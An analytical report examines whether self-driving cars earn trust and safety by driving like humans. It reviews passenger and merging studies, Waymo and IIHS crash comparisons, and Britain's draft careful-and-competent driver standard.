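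The preference for defensive driving was statistically clear in only two of the four tasks. In another, several students drove more cautiously than the defensive car, so the average choice was more aggressive than their own style. The main statistical test also counted each student's choices on different tasks as separate observations, so it treated 15 people as if they were about 60. Because the students rated liking and similarity in the same interview, some may have said a style was like their own because they liked it. The simulator didn't move, though, so hard braking didn't throw anyone forward, and a real car might have made the aggressive style even less popular.

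Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, used a driving simulator that moved. Their software learned how each of 24 people drove on a two-lane highway, then drove each person in a copy of their own style, a more cautious version and a more aggressive one. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to trust the cautious version more than the copy, while people who said they liked driving fast tended to trust the aggressive version more.

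Trust correlated only weakly with how similar the driving seemed to the passenger's own. The correlation was 0.16, which would account for less than 3% of the variation in trust. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001, but with 96 ratings a correlation at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so either the correlation or the p-value is probably a misprint.

Other simulator studies also provide evidence against copying the passenger's driving style. Most participants in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers favoured a system whose lane changes were quite unlike theirs, but they may have liked it because they had to intervene less.

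### Human drives and a machine's attempt

These experiments mostly test which human driving style passengers want, but *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) compared human driving with a machine's. In a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, 24 people rode along five miles of English country roads and villages. Two drives were replays of real people's driving, one defensive and one aggressive, and a neural network produced the third. Participants rated comfort and naturalness 24 times during each drive and once at the end.

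The table shows how much higher the odds of a good rating were for one style than another, based on ratings given during the drives.

| Comparison | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive human over machine | 7.2 times | 5.0 times |
| Aggressive human over machine | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Defensive human over aggressive human | 4.0 times | 1.9 times |

Comfort differed more between the two human drivers than between the aggressive human and the machine. At the end of the drive, passengers did not rate the aggressive human as significantly more comfortable than the machine. Gentle driving seems to have mattered more to these passengers than humanlike driving.

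The machine was also a poor comparison. Its network had learned from ten human drivers, so it was an attempt at human-like driving too, and its speed fluctuated more than the defensive driver's. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the training set was small and that the controls that turned the network's output into movement were simple. They also told participants that "natural" meant closest to their own driving, so a low score for naturalness doesn't necessarily mean that the car seemed like a machine.

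Sometimes passengers prefer machine precision. Peng and colleagues cite one study in which people thought a car more competent when it kept to the exact centre of its lane, and another in which a rigid lane-following controller received better ratings than human-like ones. They also describe an experiment that measured trust directly, using a small automated pod at a T-junction. Users trusted the pod equally whether it edged forward to "peek", as a careful driver would, or crossed confidently, as if the road were already known to be clear.

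Passengers may care more about evidence that the car has noticed a hazard. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 participants continuously rated their comfort while a car drove in a calm or a dynamic style, sometimes with a pedestrian in the scene. The pedestrian made no difference to their lowest comfort rating in the calm drive, but caused the most severe discomfort of the experiment in the dynamic one. Some participants said the calm car's timely braking had increased their trust. Early braking shows both the pedestrian and the passengers that the car will stop.

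### Telling a machine from a person

Researchers who test whether people can tell a machine driver from a human one usually assume that people will accept self-driving cars more if they can't tell the difference. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, ran such a test on real roads in Guangzhou. Their 69 passengers sat behind a thick black curtain in the back of a self-driving test car made by the Chinese company WeRide. Either the software or a human drove each of three stretches, which totalled 3.4 km. After each stretch, passengers chose between "AI driver", "not sure" and "human driver".

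If these answers are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, random guessing averages 0.5. When the software drove, the average was between 0.26 and 0.40, allowing for sampling error, so passengers detected it more often than chance would predict. When a human drove, the average was between 0.38 and 0.55, which is consistent with guessing. The human driver therefore passed the test even though passengers were not convinced that a human was driving.

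In written comments, passengers associated the software with sharp or uneven braking and rough starts, and the human drivers with smooth braking and starts. Engineers can correct these faults without copying human drivers. If they made a car smoother than any human driver, passengers might again be able to tell that software was driving, but they would have no reason to like the car less. Li and colleagues tested software that is now several years old, and a third of their passengers worked for WeRide and may have known how its cars drove.

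*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar test in which another driver was the judge. In two linked simulators, one volunteer drove straight through a junction without traffic lights while another car turned left there. Either a second volunteer or software built around a language model controlled the turning car. Across 44 tests with 22 volunteers, the drivers going straight correctly identified who or what was in control 57% of the time.

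The researchers treat this as no better than guessing, but with so few tests, the true rate could be from about 42% to 72%. Drivers rated the software 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness and the human 4.1. The experiment didn't measure trust, so the paper's suggestion that driving like a human will help people accept the cars is unproven. The software is also far from ready for a real junction, since its language model took nearly four seconds to respond even when the scene was presented in the best way.

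### Merging with an automated car

The most detailed evidence about other drivers comes from the case study in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. Researchers at Delft University of Technology put ten pairs of people in a shared virtual-reality driving simulator. In each pair, one person drove on a motorway and the other joined from a slip road. Cruise control brought both cars to the merge at set speeds, then the drivers took over and had to work out who would go first.

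Each participant drove 40 of these merges, half with the other participant and half with an automated car. The automated car used a well-known controller that plans around other drivers' likely responses. The researchers told participants that the other participant would always be driving the other car. The human-driven and automated cars had different colours so that participants could describe them separately afterwards, but nobody explained what the colours meant.

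By the usual measures, the automated car did fairly well. It had 11 collisions, against 3 between humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. The order in which the cars merged differed significantly only when the participant was on the slip road.

Participants' experience was worse than those figures suggest. They spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental effort. Participants also used buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, and at the end of the merge they said they felt safe less often after meeting the automated car.

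Of the 20 participants, 13 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One wrote that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Others called the automated cars aggressive or complained of abrupt changes of speed. Five of the 13 responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get in front, while seven became more cautious.

This is good evidence that drivers can feel less safe beside an automated car without knowing it is automated, but weaker evidence that human-likeness would fix the problem. The participants had practised ten merges with each other and none with the automated car, so they were more used to human driving. The researchers had also adapted and retuned the controller for their simulator. An abrupt, indecisive human driver would presumably have drawn the same complaints. To separate these explanations, the researchers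 would need to test another automated car that was smooth and consistent but didn't drive like a human.

The headsets also showed no rear-view mirrors, and most participants were students and researchers at the university. The question about colours may have encouraged them to look for differences, but they had reported how safe they felt during the drives before anyone asked about colours.

### The same motion under a different label

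Participants in Delft thought they were always meeting another human, so they were responding to the car's motion. When people see a sensor on a car's roof or a turquoise lamp, they also learn that a machine is driving, which may change how they respond to the same motion. A proper test would use four groups. Half the participants would meet a car that drove like a human and half a car that didn't, and the researchers would tell some people in each half that a human was driving and the others that a machine was.

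The hidden-driver experiments at Stanford and Nottingham tested only one of these combinations, a human driving a car that appeared to drive itself, so they can't show how much the label affected people's reactions.

The Delft paper summarises several field and simulator studies in which human drivers tended to follow automated cars more closely, accept shorter gaps near them or feel more comfortable around them. The researchers say this is often because drivers assume automated cars are predictable or capable. If so, people may trust a car more because they know it is automated, regardless of how it drives.

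People's stated intentions in the Chinese survey submitted to the UN suggest the opposite, perhaps because people are more cautious when imagining the encounter than in traffic. There may also be no typical response, since the drivers in Delft who noticed the difference split almost evenly between being cautious and taking the initiative.

### What pedestrians and cyclists tell surveys

Pittsburgh has had self-driving test cars on its streets for years, and its transport department surveyed pedestrians and cyclists about them between March and June 2021. Bedekar (2025) reanalysed the answers in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*. Bedekar reports more than 1,200 respondents, but the main breakdown of safety scores covers 787, who rated the safety of self-driving cars at 3.7 out of 5 on average.

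Scores rose with familiarity with technology, from an average of 2.8 among respondents who said they were not at all familiar with it to 4.0 among those who said they were extremely familiar. Younger respondents and those who had cycled on shared roads also gave higher scores. Respondents were most comfortable sharing the road with self-driving cars on streets that provided for both pedestrians and cyclists.

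None of this shows that the cars earned trust by driving like humans. The survey didn't compare cars with different driving styles, and technology enthusiasts may seek out self-driving cars and also rate them highly. Suppose that enthusiasts rate the cars 4 out of 5 and everyone else rates them 3, however the cars drive. If enthusiasts make up 80% of the people who often meet the cars and 40% of those who don't, the average rating will be 3.8 among people who often meet them and 3.4 among the rest. Meeting the cars would seem to have built trust even though nobody had changed their mind.

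Asking the same people again a year later would remove that problem, but not the effect of a crash in the news or a new cycle lane. A robotaxi company could get a clearer answer by changing how its cars brake at certain crossings in randomly chosen weeks, without announcing it. Interviewers who didn't know the schedule could ask pedestrians there how much they trusted the car they had just encountered. This would isolate the effect of the braking, and the company could film the crossings to check whether people's behaviour matched their answers.

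### Where human-like driving earns trust, and where trust is dangerous

Passengers are more comfortable with smooth, cautious driving. Some humans drive this way, but there is little evidence that passengers trust a car more because it drives like a human, or like they do themselves. A robotaxi company therefore has better reason to offer a gentle ride, perhaps with a choice of pace, than to learn each customer's driving habits.

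The case for human-like motion is stronger for other drivers. An automated car that merged in an unfamiliar way made these drivers feel less safe and took more of their attention, even though they didn't know it was automated. Human-like merging would probably help, but a consistent style they had time to learn might help as much.

The case that people trust a car more when it drives like a person is weakest for pedestrians and cyclists. They feel more comfortable when a car brakes early, but the researchers who showed this varied the braking, not how human the car seemed. The attitude surveys can't show whether seeming human makes a difference either.

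More trust can reduce safety, particularly when people act on it. Suppose a driver is following a self-driving car at 50 km/h. When the car brakes at 6 m/s², she takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. She stops just in time if she has left a gap of 1.3 seconds, but if she has left only 0.8 seconds because she trusts the car not to do anything sudden, she hits it at a relative speed of 26 km/h. Pedestrians who step out because they expect the car to stop take a similar risk.

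Passengers can also trust a car too much, and human-like motion may contribute to this. With a human driver, smooth driving is a sign of competence, because people who notice hazards early seldom need to brake hard. But a self-driving car can drive smoothly on an empty road and still be bad at detecting a child between parked vans. A robotaxi passenger can do little about that, but in a car with driver assistance, a smooth ride may lead the person supervising it to stop watching the road.

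## What the crash record shows about human-like driving

People's trust in a car is a poor guide to how often it crashes. Most public evidence on crashes comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. It also estimates 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. These figures include crashes that were the other party's fault.

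### Where "841 fewer" comes from

In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming at least one injured person per crash. Nobody can observe a crash that didn't happen, so the 841 is the difference between an estimate and a count. It is 82.1% of the injury crashes that Waymo expected human drivers to have, which gives

expected = 841 / 0.821 ≈ 1,024

observed = 1,024 − 841 = 183

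By the same calculation, 58 serious-injury crashes were expected, and 3 were observed. With a count this small, the same underlying risk could easily have produced more, but even nine crashes, roughly the top of the 95% range, would be 84% below the benchmark.

The observed crashes come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. To estimate the expected number, Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates. It counts the passenger vehicles involved in injury crashes on ordinary streets and divides by the miles that all passenger vehicles drove on those streets. A collision between two human drivers therefore counts twice, which is correct because the total mileage also includes both cars.

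Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. Finally, it adjusts for injury crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. Dividing by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696, and Waymo's 183 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure doesn't use this adjustment.

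The choice of streets matters more. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. With only 30% of the miles, San Francisco therefore accounts for over half of the expected crashes. Waymo's reduction from the benchmark is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

Waymo can't adjust its human-driver benchmark for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it can't show how dangerous it was for Waymo's cars to enter closed freeway lanes.

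### What outsiders found

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes on private property and incidents in which a person had been driving. That left 736 crashes from all companies. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver.

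Over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower. These results support Waymo's own figures well, but they aren't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions.

Results varied between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 3% more, based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. That is plausible, since Waymo (2025) notes that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries. In IIHS's figures for San Francisco, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

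IIHS also used a much lower human benchmark for San Francisco, 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, partly because its area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Adjusting for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, would raise that benchmark to about 1.9. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be about 64% lower, not 90%. The size of the benefit in San Francisco depends on which human drivers are in the comparison, but Waymo's rate is well below the human rate either way.

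The cyclist figures have less outside support. Teoh and colleagues found three police-reportable collisions between driverless Waymos and cyclists, compared with the two or three expected at the human rate. Waymo's newer count is much larger and more convincing, with 9 injury crashes where 65 were expected, but IIHS's data end too early to confirm it.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, since nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS analysed. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark.

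According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for its cars than for human drivers generally. The figure was 90% when compared with drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. Claims don't cover every crash, though, because a driver who rear-ends a Waymo will usually have no claim against it.

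Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. At the rate in IIHS's human data, average drivers would have been involved in about six over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes yet. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance, so the same reduction may not hold on country roads.

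### Cruise and the limits of sobriety

No other company in IIHS's data published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, driverless Waymos crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while driverless Cruise cars crashed significantly more often. The rates included very minor contacts. They don't describe any current service, because they are from an earlier period and Cruise has since stopped operating robotaxis.

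In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Self-driving cars have none of these failings, and Waymo's cars may be safer mainly because they differ from people in this way. But Cruise's cars had the same advantage, so Waymo must also be doing something else well, such as detecting hazards, planning around them or choosing easier routes.

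A low crash rate therefore doesn't show that a car benefits from driving like a person, because the car's competence, the norms it follows and the way it moves all affect the rate. Breaking the crashes down by type at least shows where other people's expectations could have affected the outcome.

| Type of injury crash, to June 2026 | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle, nobody else involved | 72 | 2 | −97% |
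| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Following on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Being predictable to other drivers doesn't keep a car from hitting a lamp post, so Waymo avoided the 70 or so single-vehicle crashes through more competent driving alone. At junctions, predictability may have helped, but so would stopping at red lights and judging the speed of oncoming cars better than the drivers at Jackson Hole did.

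### Comparing crashes without mileage

Researchers can include companies that don't publish mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that self-driving cars and people have. The best-known early attempt was a 2024 paper by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding in *Nature Communications*. They matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with self-driving or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

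These two results suggest specific weaknesses, but they are hard to interpret without mileage. Suppose two fleets are equally safe at every hour, but one does 10% of its driving at dusk and the other does 2%. Dusk crashes will then make up five times as large a share of the first fleet's record. Matching crashes by weather or type of road doesn't remove this problem. Similarly, 41% of Waymo's crashes in IIHS's data happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but this may be because robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

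The 2024 paper also mixed cars that drive themselves with cars that a person has to supervise. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed driverless cars separately and found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human drivers. Jang warns that the two turning results are answers to different questions and doesn't try to reconcile them. Jang used a language model to sort the crash reports by type, and one check that used the recorded turning movements instead did not confirm the result in every version of the comparison. For Waymo, the junction figures that take mileage into account are stronger evidence than either paper.

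### When someone hits the car from behind

Rear-end collisions are more directly relevant to human-like driving. They often happen because the driver behind expected the car in front to keep going. If self-driving cars brake where a person wouldn't, human drivers will probably rear-end them more often.

Jang cites a 2017 analysis of California's reports on early tests of self-driving cars, which found that in most crashes another driver rear-ended the test car, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. But if a car rarely hits anything itself, crashes in which others hit it will always make up a high share of its total.

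According to IIHS, another driver ran into the back of a driverless Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes. These made up 20% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers. Per million miles, however, Waymos were hit from behind less often than human-driven vehicles (0.26 times compared with 0.43). Waymo's share was higher only because its rate of other crashes was even further below that of human drivers.

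Teoh and colleagues report this as a 40% reduction, but with only 13 crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% below the human rate to 3% above it. The result is clearer for the opposite kind of crash, in which a Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle. This happened only twice, 91% less often per mile than with human drivers.

Waymo's table covers more than five times the distance, but it combines crashes in which a Waymo hit the car ahead with those in which it was hit from behind. Each two-car rear-end crash involves one of each, so average human drivers should hit and be hit equally often. They would therefore be hit from behind in roughly 85 of the 169 expected injury crashes. If Waymo's 88 crashes split 13 to 2, as in IIHS's data, other drivers hit a Waymo from behind in about 76 of them.

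That is only 10% below the human average, while Waymo's injury crashes as a whole were 82% below it. The result is similar for crashes that set off an airbag, with about 29 expected and 29 observed. The estimate leaves out pile-ups and assumes the split has stayed the same. It may also make Waymo look better than it is, because a rear-end collision with an empty car can injure fewer people.

By this estimate, Waymo's cars almost never run into other people, and they get hit about as often as anyone else does. If their braking had doubled the risk of being hit from behind, there would have been around 170 injury crashes of that kind. So Waymo's cars probably don't surprise the drivers behind them much more than human drivers do, or at least such surprises probably don't often end in injury.

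The cars' braking may still cause problems. Some human drivers get hit because they noticed a hazard late and had to brake hard. A car that always watches the road should avoid this, so one might expect other drivers to hit it less often than average. The crashes it avoids by noticing hazards early could be hiding crashes caused by its unnecessary stops.

### What the totals miss about braking

Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Without the dominant operator, the ratio for self-driving cars was one to seven, with a very wide margin of error.

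Traffic researchers use this method because they often lack mileage data. They assume that the number of times others hit a car reflects how much it drives. The method becomes unreliable if the car's own braking causes others to hit it. Suppose a fleet hits others once for every four times they hit it. If sudden braking then doubled the number of times others hit it, the ratio would fall to one for every eight, and the fleet would seem to have become better at avoiding collisions.

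Jang recognises this problem and checks for it by looking at whether the cars were moving at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of self-driving cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones, and Jang sees no sign in this of a bias from abrupt braking. The check is weak, though, because a car that brakes suddenly is often still moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

Self-driving cars were stationary unusually often in other crashes. They were stationary in 65% of the crashes in which a vehicle heading the same way sideswiped them, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. In collisions between vehicles on crossing paths, the figures were 20% and 0.4%. Some of these self-driving cars may have stopped sensibly to avoid a worse crash, while others may have been blocking someone's way, as robotaxis did on narrow streets in San Francisco.

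IIHS's coding is slight evidence that the car in front is sometimes to blame for a rear-end crash. In the 53 police-reportable rear-end crashes across all companies, including those during supervised tests, a self-driving car ran into another vehicle in 3. But the researchers judged the self-driving car to be the main contributor, or possibly so, in 7. So in at least four crashes, they thought the self-driving car may have been mainly responsible even though it hadn't hit the vehicle in front. They don't give reasons, but an unnecessary stop is an obvious possibility.

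The companies' descriptions may make such cases look rarer than they are. From these descriptions, Jang's language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded damage indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The model had instructions to ignore blame, but its answers still tended to reflect the companies' framing. IIHS's researchers relied on the same kind of description and may have been influenced too.

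Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which the robotaxi made no contact with another vehicle. For example, if a robotaxi stops suddenly, the driver behind stops in time, and a third car runs into that driver, the crash isn't counted. This is fair to both sides, because police records also leave out vehicles that made no contact. But a comparison of crash rates can therefore miss some of the harm that unpredictable braking causes.

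### Before and after the assertive style

Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025, and newspapers had noticed by June. If driving more like people affected the cars' safety, their crash rate might have changed.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It reports 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The figures to June 2026 are 93% fewer for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. There is no sign of harm, and perhaps a small improvement for cyclists.

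But the later figures include all the earlier miles, which make up about a fifth of the total and dilute any change. Subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives the figures for the period between them, and for Phoenix and San Francisco the totals go back to before the change. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports 13 crashes that set off an airbag over 44 million miles in those two cities to the end of 2024. The later counts can be calculated from the miles and crash rates that Waymo published for December 2025 and June 2026.

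| Phoenix and San Francisco | Million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2024, before the change | 44 | 13 | 0.30 |
| 2025, the year of the change | 78 | 23 | 0.29 |
| January to June 2026, after the change | 52 | 18 | 0.34 |

The rate barely changed, but with so few crashes, the true rate after the change could be anywhere from about 40% lower than before to more than twice as high. Injury crashes in the same two cities, by contrast, fell from 0.66 per million miles up to December 2025 to 0.50 in the first half of 2026. That fall could also be due to chance, and two-thirds of the miles in the earlier figure were driven in 2025, when the driving style was already changing.

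The counts for people outside cars are even smaller. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's totals across all its cities grew by two injury crashes each for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, while its cars drove about 100 million more miles. The totals for the previous 171 million miles were five, seven and six, respectively. These numbers are reassuring about Waymo's safety, but one more crash in any group would raise that group's latest rate by half.

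Waymo's mileage in Los Angeles also grew, from about 5 million at the end of 2024 to 67 million, and the comparison began including Atlanta in 2026, along with some miles driven there earlier. The company kept improving its software too, so better detection of cyclists could have hidden the harm from a change in driving style, or produced a benefit unrelated to style. Waymo doesn't separate its results by software version, because smaller groups would make the comparison less precise.

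The benchmark also changed, falling in San Francisco from 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in the December 2025 figures to 6.71 in the June 2026 figures. At the older rate, Waymo would have reported about 63 more crashes avoided for the same driving. Waymo's crashes per mile are therefore more reliable for comparisons over time than the percentage reduction. NHTSA also relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025, but companies must still report every injury and airbag crash, so this shouldn't affect the counts used here.

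The public figures are consistent with David Margines's claim that the new style made Waymo's cars safer, but equally consistent with no effect or a modest increase in risk.

### A trial of driving style

To isolate the effect of driving style, a company would have to change style alone. It could run two versions of its software with identical detection and emergency braking, one using the older, deferential style and the other the assertive one. Both would first have to pass the company's normal safety tests and obey the same traffic laws. The company would then randomly assign where and when each version drove.

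Assigning the styles car by car would make the best use of the miles, but pedestrians and drivers would meet both versions on the same street and couldn't learn what to expect from either. If predictability depends on experience, the trial would miss part of the effect. A better trial would give every car in a district the same style for several months and then switch, with districts switching at different times.

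A third driving style, consistent but unlike a person's, would show whether people can learn to cope with such a car as well as with the human-like version. For example, the car might always stop well short of a junction and wait the same length of time.

Comparing two driving styles by crashes alone would take too long. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a trial would need about 530 million miles in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in injury crashes. At its early 2026 pace, the whole fleet would need more than five years to complete the trial.

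The company could get results sooner by measuring how hard the driver behind has to brake, how often pedestrians step back, and how often two road users start moving at the same time and then both stop. If a following driver had to brake hard once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), the fleet could collect enough cases in about two days, although the trial would still have to run for months to give people time to learn. Outside researchers should choose the measures in advance and analyse the recordings without knowing which style the car was using. They would also have to check that the measures predict injuries, because a style that makes people brake more often at low speed may still cause fewer injuries.

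## The careful and competent driver as a standard: British law and Waymo's Reference Driver

The crash comparisons measure Waymo's cars against average drivers, but British law sets a higher standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government is now working out what that means for a machine. Waymo has built a computer model of a careful and competent driver to compare its cars with.

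### What the Act requires

A company that wants to run self-driving cars in Great Britain will need authorisation from the transport secretary, who has to decide whether the cars can drive themselves safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will guide that decision. The Act says the government must write it with the aim that authorised cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads will be safer than they would be without the cars. The Department for Transport published the draft on 17 June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

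A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second if people took robotaxis instead of trains. Rail travel is safer than even good driving, so cars as safe as careful drivers could still add to the number of injuries.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that "careful and competent" comes from the law on human drivers, where it is the benchmark for safe driving. Driving that falls below the standard is careless, and driving that falls far below it is dangerous. A court judges how a person drove and not only what happened, so it can convict a driver who hit nobody.

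The Law Commissions, the bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three possible safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. A car that is never at fault but is often hit from behind would meet the second standard but might not meet the third. Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, so in 2022 the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary.

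### Ten principles and no number

Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one, mainly because British trials will be too small to supply the data. Suppose 100 cars drive five million miles in their first year. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, average American drivers would have about one serious-injury crash over that distance, and by luck alone they would have none in about one year out of three, so a first year without such a crash would prove very little. The department adds that crash rates vary between types of road, that some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and that crash figures arrive too late to help with authorisation.

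The draft therefore describes behaviours that an examiner can look for in advance. These behaviours cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users, and road and weather conditions. Britain's driving-test agency has already adapted its examiners' framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, using as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

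Several of the ten draft principles are relevant to human-like driving. Principle 1 is that self-driving cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits and temporary restrictions. Principle 5 requires predictability, which includes "behaving in a way other road users understand" and signalling clearly. Principle 7 covers interaction with other road users, and includes being considerate around people at greater risk, such as cyclists, children and disabled people. Principle 8 is that the cars should respond safely to instructions from the emergency services and other officials, which would cover a traffic break.

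Under Principle 10, designers should take account of "the specificities of the territory" where a car will operate. When a company compares its car with human drivers, or uses data from them, the data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That wording largely settles which human a car should resemble, and it means a company could not defend an illegal habit by showing that most drivers have it. A company that trained its driving policy on clips of American traffic would also need British data, or a good argument that the streets are comparable.

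Principles 1 and 5 conflict wherever most drivers break a rule. If traffic is moving at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, the driver behind a self-driving car may expect it to do 35. The draft does not rank the principles, but its wording on speed limits makes 35 hard to justify.

The Law Commissions had asked about such conflicts in 2018, in the first consultation of their review. They asked whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, for instance to let an ambulance through, whether it should be able to exceed the speed limit by the margin that police tolerate, and whether it could edge forward through a crowd if a pedestrian who refused to move might get hurt. The draft principles mention no tolerance for speeding, which answers the second question. They do not mention pavements, but the Highway Code forbids driving on them except to reach property or in an emergency, and advises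 against mounting the kerb to make way for an emergency vehicle. Edging forward would be hard to reconcile with Principle 7 if it risked injury. The draft gives no guidance on how close a car may creep to pedestrians if it will always stop, and without some creeping a robotaxi outside a football ground could be stuck until the crowd disperses.

The department left several things out. It treats the ability to drive without human monitoring as implied, and deals with cyber security and explainability elsewhere. Other parts of the regime will cover seat belts, passengers' wellbeing, software updates and the sharing of lessons from incidents. Explainability is the most awkward omission, because whether a car was careful depends partly on what its software had detected, and street video often can't show that. Investigators will have to rely on the Act's separate powers to obtain data from companies.

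### Too low, too vague, too cautious

The government had asked for evidence in the summer of 2025. The Department for Transport's other *Automated vehicles* paper (2026) summarises the 80 responses, 65 of which came from organisations. Some respondents thought the standard too low because, in their view, it implied that the government accepted the current number of road deaths and took no account of the advantages of a machine that never gets distracted. Others thought it too vague to apply, and a few pointed out that even the case law on bad driving sets no absolute standard. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, warned that people may understand the phrase differently in different countries and driving environments.

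One respondent worried that a standard above careful and competent would produce cars that other road users find too cautious. The consultation paper adds that human drivers might respond by driving more aggressively. Whether that happens depends on how a company meets the higher standard. Drivers will cut in front of a car that leaves a much longer gap, but those behind it won't notice if it becomes safer by detecting cyclists sooner.

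The department kept the standard at careful and competent. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that respondents had suggested many of the same behaviours for both. It also expected a higher standard to delay the cars and their safety benefits.

People may still want self-driving cars to be safer than a careful and competent driver. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 36.8% of respondents would use a self-driving car that was as safe as such a driver, 56.5% would use one that was slightly safer, and about three-quarters would use one that was much safer. Passengers couldn't detect a slight difference in crash risk by riding in the car, so in practice these people would be relying on what they had heard about it.

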